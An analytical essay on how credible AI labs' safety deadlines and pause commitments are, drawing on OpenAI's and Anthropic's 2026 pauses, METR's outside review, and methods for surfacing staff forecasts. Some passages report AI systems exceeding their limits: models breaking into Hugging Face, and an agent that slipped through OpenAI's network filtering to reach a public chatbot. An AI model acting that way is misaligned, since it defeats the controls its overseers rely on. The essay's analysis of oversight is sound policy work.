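A reader judging a promised date can start with the lab's estimate of how likely it is to meet that date. If the lab publishes no probability, its reasons for choosing the date can help. If it chose the date because powerful AI may arrive soon afterwards, the date is weak evidence of how long the work will take.

A project's resources can be checked long before its deadline. A lab that promises computing power or staff should say how much the project will get each year and, if the amount is a percentage, what it is a percentage of. If OpenAI had published Superalignment's share every quarter, outsiders could have seen the shortfall by the end of 2023. Resources include people, so a reorganization is a reason to ask who is now responsible for the date and whether they still think it is realistic.

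The definition of done should be clear enough that someone outside the lab could tell whether it had been met. A lab could be shown to have missed "Our monitoring will catch at least 95% of a set of planted attacks that an outside group designs", but it could claim that almost any system met "We will have robust monitoring". Keeping a copy of the original wording is useful because a lab may later describe its promise more broadly, as OpenAI did in 2024.

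Finally, compare the lab's earlier dates with what happened:

| Goal and date | Confidence stated | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | Optimistic, no guarantee | Unsolved, and the team dissolved in 2024 |
| OpenAI: automated research intern by September 2026 | "Plausible" | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic: find holes in safeguards as well as paid outsiders by January 2027 | "Moderate confidence" | Met almost three months early, according to Anthropic |

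This record is far too short to give a reliable correction factor, such as adding 50% to every safety date. The labs say they met both of the goals they have finished. Even if labs met only 22% of such dates, the chance of two successes out of two would still be about one in 20:

*0.22² ≈ 0.05*

Abandoned projects make a correction factor even harder to calculate. Suppose a lab announces five safety projects, finishes three in 80%, 100% and 120% of the planned time, and quietly drops the other two. The finished projects took as long as planned on average, so a correction factor based on them would leave promised dates unchanged, even though two of the five projects produced nothing.

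The record of past software projects is a rough guide to dates for well-defined engineering. Larger projects in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review had a median overrun of about 20%, so a 12-month security upgrade might well take more than 14 months. Those projects had a recognizable finished product. Nobody has a comparable record for alignment research, so adding 20% to a date for solving alignment would only make a guess look precise.

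## Whether commitments to pause can be believed

A lab that promises to pause agrees to stop if a specified condition is met, rather than by a set date. If the lab carries on, outsiders often can't tell whether the condition hasn't been met or the lab has broken its promise.

To be checkable, a promise to pause must specify five things: a capability threshold, the evidence that would count as crossing it, who must declare that a model has crossed it, what the lab will then do, and the condition for resuming. A journalist could check most of this hypothetical promise: "If a model completes three of ten hacking tasks set by outside testers, our head of safety will announce it within a week and we will stop training larger models. We will start again when the same testers have tried for a month to steal the model and failed."

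Real promises are often much vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he added, "we would stop". The threshold is a belief held by Anthropic's leaders, and Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change it or when the company could start again. He may be sincere, but nobody outside the company could tell if he broke the promise.

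### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, was more definite. The company tied its safety levels to what a model could do, and committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level. The only allowance it made for rivals was in a footnote about an extreme emergency. If, say, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

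In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy the promise to pause regardless of what other developers do. It now promises to delay development when it lacks a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine the pace of development.

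The company could therefore find a model dangerous and keep training because a rival was close behind. Rivals may usually be that close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

OpenAI's wording looks firmer, but read literally, it lets the company resume development once it has specified safeguard and security standards, which it writes itself. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the commitment, which applies when a model reaches "Critical", the top risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

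The 2025 version of the framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can partly check what a rival has already done, whereas Anthropic's condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is.

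The weaker promise may still be more believable. If Anthropic would never have kept the 2023 version with a rival close behind, the 2026 version more accurately describes what it will do. But a promise doesn't constrain a lab much if the lab can rewrite it as the threshold approaches. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework in August, just as one of its models neared the Critical level. Nolan notes that EU law has required leading labs to adopt some such policy since August 2025, though the framework itself is voluntary.

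### Where the trigger can fail

Suppose a model really has crossed a threshold. Before the lab stops, its tests have to detect this, the warning has to survive the reporting chain, the leaders have to declare the threshold crossed, and they have to act despite competition. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps went right:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Tests detect the capability | 0.8 |
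| The warning survives reporting | 0.7 |
| Leaders declare the threshold crossed | 0.6 |
| Leaders act despite competition | 0.5 |

*0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17*

The lab pauses only about 17% of the time, even though each step has at least a 50% chance of succeeding and nobody has to lie. Perfect tests would raise the figure only to 21%. It would rise to 34% if the leaders always acted on what they had declared, and to 66% if every step had a 90% chance of succeeding.

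Softened estimates do more damage here than they do to a schedule, because a slightly lower number can mean no halt at all. Say the testers think there is a 50% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and the lab's rule is to halt at 40% or more. Two managers each take a fifth off:

*0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32*

Training continues. If the lab instead halted whenever it couldn't rule out the capability, meaning whenever the probability was above 10%, it would take eight such managers to prevent the halt. A lab that expects its managers to soften bad news should therefore set a low threshold for halting.

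A dramatic incident makes some of these steps unnecessary. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the problem is apparent without a test, and managers can't easily play it down. Only the last two steps remain, so the chance of a halt rises to 30% using the same invented numbers.

### Cheap to make, costly to keep

Imagine a young lab that promises a three-month pause if a certain ability appears. At its present size the pause would cost $30 million in lost business, and it sees a 10% chance of ever having to pay. In return it gets recruits, good press and friendlier regulators. A few years later the ability appears, and the lab is now so large that the same pause would cost $6 billion:

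*expected cost when the lab promises: 0.1 × $30 million = $3 million*

*cost when it has to keep the promise: $6 billion*

Even if the same people run the lab throughout and sincerely mean their commitment to pause when they make it, they could still change their minds when they face what they would lose by pausing.

Breaking the promise might also drive employees away. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

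Money isn't the only reason to carry on. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley imagines a lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. How bad depends on the lead. If a pause would raise the lab's own chance of success to 90%, but a rival might get there first with probability *q*, pausing is worthwhile only when:

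*0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q > 0.8*

*q < 1/3*

Anthropic's clause about having a lead follows roughly this logic. But people at the rival lab can reason the same way, and then neither lab stops, even if each would prefer that both did.

Lab staff have publicly described this problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

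The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen. So some of the people who would have to keep a commitment to pause were saying, alongside their staff, that the pressure against pausing alone is intense. The last step in the calculation is therefore probably the weak one. The letter didn't commit any company to a pause.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned the same month that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

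### Had OpenAI already crossed its red line?

OpenAI's halt clause had its first serious test in July, after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

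Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had met the definition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it looked "awfully like" at least the unreleased one had. But Johnson also said the company could argue otherwise, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the break-in might not have been severe enough.

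These critics were judging from one incident and OpenAI's short account of it, and they could have been wrong. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report instead. In early August, OpenAI still classed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, the level below Critical.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. In both disputes, the company interpreted its own rule and decided whether it had complied. A lab that does this can avoid a pause without breaking its promises as it interprets them.

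### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On August 7 OpenAI did act on the rule, for a different model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it hadn't yet released. The company had run the tests over the previous few days and reached the conclusion the night before. Bad news from the testers became public within days, much faster than the reporting failures at NASA or HealthCare.gov would suggest.

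Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the framework's requirements. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and halted only the work on the model that didn't meet the new controls, while testing continued.

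News of a broader pause came on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter controls to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI had stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter rules. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) for longer. No written rule called for a two-week pause after a break-in, so the pause was mainly the executives' decision, although Astra's test results would have required some action anyway.

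Constantin reported that the new monitoring required an ongoing increase of about 20% in computing power. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic thought its guardrails prevented the behavior that might require a pause. Nolan later wrote that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic held back that summer.

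On August 28, Nolan reports, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Four days later it formally classed Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon. Astra was public by September 9, less than five weeks after OpenAI had first said it couldn't rule out the danger.

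OpenAI didn't necessarily break its promise to "halt further development", because the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it says it built them. Many readers would still have expected the halt to last longer. In practice, OpenAI could get past the Critical level in about a month.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. On September 20, an AI agent that was meant to train on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for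 its most capable models.

OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and specialists had to attack the system again to look for others. Training restarted on October 1 after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause did not cover work on less capable models or use of the top models without tools.

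This came closer than the August pause to having all five parts, but OpenAI wrote the conditions after the event. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to make that a formal practice.

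### Anthropic's threshold and its delay

On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company cited its overall rate of progress as well as its expectations for future models.

Anthropic didn't have to stop training as a result, because it treats this threshold as an early warning. That probably made the crossing easier to declare. Leaders who know that declaring a threshold crossed will mean losing months of training have a strong reason to find the evidence unclear. Milder consequences make an honest declaration more likely, but they also protect people less.

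On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and reports his statement that no incident had caused the delay. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, not required by the threshold.

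The delay involved some real sacrifices. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other safety projects. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but it kept selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research.

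Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much difference this makes. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and its model suggests that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Taking the middle of that range:

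*2.5 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 0.06*

The six-week delay therefore postpones the danger by about 6% of that time, mainly because research doesn't stop. Staff can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when the run starts.

Even if the estimate is right, the safety teams get up to six extra weeks to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, which is why Anthropic wanted the time. But they get almost no extra time before AI in general becomes dangerous.

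Lifland expects more from another measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. He estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models are still to come, and even then the waits would add up to only 84 days.

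Outsiders can't be sure that a lab claiming to delay its work has changed its plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use the computing power for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were faking the delay. That offers some protection, but only if an insider knows the original schedule and is willing to speak.

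### How hard a test 2026 was

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | Written rule or executives' choice | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | Written rule | Testing, and work that met the controls |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced August 18 | Some frontier training, with larger runs held back longer | Mainly choice | Other work, then smaller-scale training |
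| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Choice | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Choice | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models |

OpenAI shut down most work on its best models for 11 days for safety reasons, even though it was in a fierce race. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Leaders acted by choice in three of the four cases, so a lab may stop even when its rules don't require it to.

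But a lab that pauses voluntarily can also choose to resume, and none of these pauses set a lab back very much. The broadest lasted 11 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its delay. Dearnaley also points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn, so Anthropic may have fallen less far behind than its six-week delay suggests.

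OpenAI's engineers also knew how to work on the problem behind its pauses. They could close a gap in a network filter, test it again and restart. If a lab found that its model was deceiving people and nobody knew how to prevent it, there might be no fix to finish by January, and the pause could last for years while competitors overtook it. Lifland's group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. No lab has stopped for anything like that long while its rivals carried on, and after the July letter there seems to be little reason to expect one to.

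Anthropic's delay will provide a smaller test. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Security projects often run late. If this one does, Anthropic's leaders will have to choose between waiting longer and deciding that what they have is good enough.

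## Ways to bring private estimates into the open

When Anthropic's leaders decide in January whether to extend their delay, many of their staff will already have opinions about whether the security work is good enough. The leaders can hear those opinions through managers, who may soften them, or ask staff directly. Companies and researchers have tried several ways of asking directly, and each fixes a different problem. For example, a survey can bypass timid managers, but it won't help if the engineers themselves are too optimistic.

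### Asking for a probability

An anonymous survey mainly counters the mum effect. The engineer gives her estimate to whoever runs the survey, so the managers above her can't lower it on the way up. She also doesn't have to tell anyone to their face that their project is in trouble.

How much an engineer can say in a survey depends on the questions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its coarse answer options and leading wording. A better survey would accept any number from 0% to 100% and ask about something people can check later, such as "What is the probability that outside testers will get past this safeguard within four weeks?" Leaving out any mention of a capability threshold or a launch avoids hinting at the answer the company would like.

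If the organizers want to clear up misunderstandings, they should send the same message to everyone and keep the first answers. They should also publish all the answers instead of one summary figure. Suppose 14 of 20 engineers put the chance that a safeguard fails at 2% and the other six put it at 60%. The median is 2% and the mean is about 19%, and a reader couldn't tell from either figure that six engineers think the safeguard will probably fail.

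Once people know what happened, they can grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an engineer forecasts whether four pieces of safety work will finish on time:

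| Work | Her forecast | On time? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Safeguards | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Security | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Outside testing | 40% | No | 0.16 |

*Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16) ÷ 4 = 0.075*

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. An official plan that treated all four as certain would score 0.5, because it was completely wrong about two. Four forecasts are too few to judge anyone by, but after a hundred or so, a manager who wanted to dismiss an engineer as "always negative" could check the engineer's record.

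Brier scores are much less useful for disasters. As long as no catastrophe happens, someone who put the risk at 0.01% will score slightly better than someone who said 1%, even if 1% was right. A lab can only grade its staff on smaller, more frequent events, and people who forecast those well may not be good at judging catastrophes.

Staff may also doubt that a survey is anonymous, especially if it asks for their team and only three people work on that safeguard. The statistician Stanley Warner devised a partial solution in 1965, called randomized response. In a simple version, each employee privately flips a coin before answering whether she thinks the risk is above 10%. If it lands heads she says yes regardless, and if it lands tails she tells the truth. Suppose 65% say yes:

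*share who really think so ≈ 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.30*

No one can tell whether a particular employee said yes because of the coin. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, twice what it would be if everyone answered honestly without a coin. With only 16 answers, it would be about 47 points, which makes the result useless.

### Prediction markets

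In an internal prediction market, employees trade shares that pay out if an event happens. For example, a share might pay $1 if testing finishes by June 1. If it trades at 20 cents, the traders together put the chance at roughly 20%. An engineer who thinks the official date is wrong can profit from her opinion without telling her boss. A market can also combine what different teams know, which helps when a launch depends on five teams that each see only their own work.

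In *Prediction Markets* (2004), the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz describe an early trial that Gerhard Ortner ran at Siemens in Austria in the late 1990s, using a prediction market on whether a software project would meet its deadline. The market indicated that Siemens would definitely miss the deadline, even when the company's ordinary planning tools suggested that the team could meet it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one project, and anyone who assumed that software is always late would have made the same forecast.

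Bo Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) provide broader evidence in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, a study of markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company they call Firm X. The markets improved on the forecasts of the companies' experts at all three, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. The reduction in the typical error is smaller, because the errors are squared:

*1 − √0.75 ≈ 13%*

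A market would reduce a typical expert error of ten days to a little under nine. That is an improvement, and probably an inexpensive one, but it would disappoint a lab that expected the market to reveal the true date.

Traders in Google's markets were also too optimistic, and overpaid for shares in outcomes that would be good for the company. In an earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new employees were especially optimistic and that optimism increased after Google's share price rose. Fast-growing AI labs have many new employees, many of whom own stock. Anonymous trading lets pessimists express their views, but it doesn't make other traders less optimistic. The bias at Google shrank over time because more experienced and successful traders bet against it.

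A prediction market with few traders is easy to distort. A manager could buy shares in the official date just before a review, and if only a dozen people know enough to bet against the manager, the price may stay too high. Prizes also have to be large enough to interest people who are busy with a launch. Traders have no sensible reason to bet that AI will cause a catastrophe, since they might not survive to collect.

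Executives can ignore a market's price, as they can ignore a memo. But the market's dated record would make it harder for them to claim later that nobody had doubts.

### Premortems

A premortem is a meeting in which a team imagines that its project has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader says the plan has failed disastrously, everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, and then each person reads out one reason at a time.

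The exercise mainly helps people get past the mum effect, because their task is to find problems and those who find them look cleverer than those who can't. Klein recalls a session at a large company where an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. The executive probably wouldn't have raised this at an ordinary planning meeting.

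The evidence that premortems work is fairly thin. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an imagined event when told it had definitely happened, though more reasons aren't necessarily better ones. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked students to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and those who did a premortem lost more confidence in it than those who used other methods, such as listing arguments for and against. But nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

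Imagining failure may not lead people to predict later completion dates. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to describe pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks, but this had little effect on their predictions because they thought the scenarios were implausible. So a lab should use premortems to find out what might go wrong, and another method to estimate dates.

A premortem also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the room will hear about the problems. If the project's manager writes the summary, they can soften it as they could any other report. Sending the staff's original notes to the people who sign the risk report would prevent this, but staff might write less if they knew those people would read their notes.

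### Correcting a schedule with past projects

Surveys and prediction markets collect what people already believe, so they can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Reference-class forecasting can, because it bases estimates on how long similar past projects took.

Suppose a lab plans to start a security upgrade on January 1, 2027 and finish in ten months. It finds ten similar projects and divides the time each one took by the time in its original plan:

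*0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1*

Only three of the ten finished on time, which puts the chance of meeting the official date at about 30%. The median is halfway between 1.2 and 1.3, and eight of the ten projects took no more than 1.6 times as long as planned:

*date with a 50% chance: 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 months, or mid-January 2028*

*date with an 80% chance: 10 × 1.6 = 16 months, or May 1, 2028*

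The lab could still keep November 1, 2027 as a target, but it should publish the later dates as its estimate.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used records of real projects to compare the method with common alternatives. It performed best at forecasting both cost and time, but it needs a record of similar projects, which alignment research lacks.

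Managers can still get the answer they want by choosing which projects count as similar. If someone at the invented lab excluded the two slowest projects as exceptional, the median would fall from 1.25 to 1.15, and the 50% date would move a month earlier. Managers who know that the finance department will multiply every plan by 1.25 can also submit eight months instead of ten and end up with the schedule they wanted. Someone who doesn't need the project approved should therefore choose the comparison projects, preferably before seeing the plan.

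### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can do all of this and keep the results to itself, but outside reviewers can compare what staff believe with what the public hears, as METR did at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

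The interviews provided explanations that the benchmark scores alone could not. Brinsa reports that, according to one researcher, some ideas used to go untested because the coding alone could take two days, but staff now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Fifteen interviews can reveal such disagreements but not how common each view is, so a random survey would still be useful.

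METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. A similar outside check could have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge within months, so losing this one matters even if Anthropic had nothing to hide.

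Anthropic's control over what METR could publish changed during 2026. In October, METR published a short assessment of another part of the August risk report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. For the two studies that METR published in November, Anthropic could only redact non-public information:

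| METR's work in 2026 | What a company could remove or stop | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, February to March | Non-public information about itself; it could also leave silently before approving any | That METR thought a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
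| Two studies of automated research at Anthropic, November | Non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

Anthropic made no redactions when it had a veto, but under the better terms it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This is understandable because Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the internal risk report, while the team behind the November studies had seen far more sensitive material. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

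METR could at least tell readers how much was missing. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) set out four questions about redactions: how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction mattered to a point on which METR disagreed. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred in the text. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, which every outside reviewer should probably ask.

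Reviewers also improve a report before the public sees it. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine and three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The public gets a more accurate report but learns less about how accurate the company was without help.

The right to leave silently is potentially a bigger problem than redactions. Suppose reviewers find something serious at 30% of companies, and half of those companies then withdraw:

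*serious problems among published results: 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 18%*

Readers would think that serious problems were much rarer than they are, even if every published word was true. METR has acknowledged such limits. It wrote that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected how it designed the pilot.

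In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that this dependence makes METR nearly worthless as a check. Gyges points out that METR has few staff, that some have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke its access. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work.

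A reviewer with no power over a company can still embarrass it, as long as the company lets the reviewer publish. Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, but he was writing in September, before METR publicly questioned Anthropic's finding about its July models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six people, with company computers and office space, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Working alongside staff should make it easier for the reviewers to hear doubts that wouldn't come up in a scheduled interview, but it could also make them reluctant to criticize people they see every day.

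### Auditors that companies have to hire

Labs can decide whether to invite outside reviewers, as Anthropic did with METR. Illinois has started to change this with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may bring in auditors sooner, because its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire theirs by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would probably suffer only bad publicity.

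Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee honest results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

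A government could copy the random assignment and the central fund for AI labs fairly easily. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because nobody has an instrument that measures how likely a model is to deceive its makers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature for this reason. She writes that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She would rather companies publish more of their evidence so that outsiders can develop those standards.

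Until they do, auditors can check simpler facts, such as whether the lab tested the same model it released, whether "none of the participants" means none, and what happened to the last ten written warnings.

### What it costs to ask

People answer differently when their answers have consequences. Suppose a lab promises to pause if its staff's average estimate of a serious problem reaches 10%. All 100 employees privately believe the chance is 8%, but five of them want a pause for other reasons and answer 100%:

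*(95 × 8% + 5 × 100%) ÷ 100 = 12.6%*

Five people have stopped the lab by giving high estimates. The median would still be 8%, so using it would prevent this. But if those five were the only engineers who had seen a real flaw, the median would hide their warning. People who own stock have an incentive to answer too low.

Grading the forecasts gives staff some reason to be honest, because a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting what she really believes. Unfortunately, the penalty for shading an answer is small. If she believes 30% and says 10%, her expected score gets worse by the square of the difference:

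*(0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04*

If a high survey result would trigger a pause, hardly anyone would give up a large gain in the value of their shares to answer honestly. A lab could reduce the temptation to answer dishonestly by using a high result to trigger an independent test instead. The lab would then investigate any real flaw an employee had seen, and an exaggerated answer would lead to a few weeks of extra work.

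Published estimates can also help competitors. If Anthropic revealed which kinds of research its models had sped up most, other labs would know where to invest. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, called the missing material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

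Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. This seems a reasonable compromise, because Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy is that rivals would benefit, and a committee that kept the report confidential wouldn't help them. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, or about having to give the same copy to every parliament that asked. It could also publish the evidence after a year or so, when much of it would be less useful to competitors, though that would be too late to affect decisions about the models the evidence describes.

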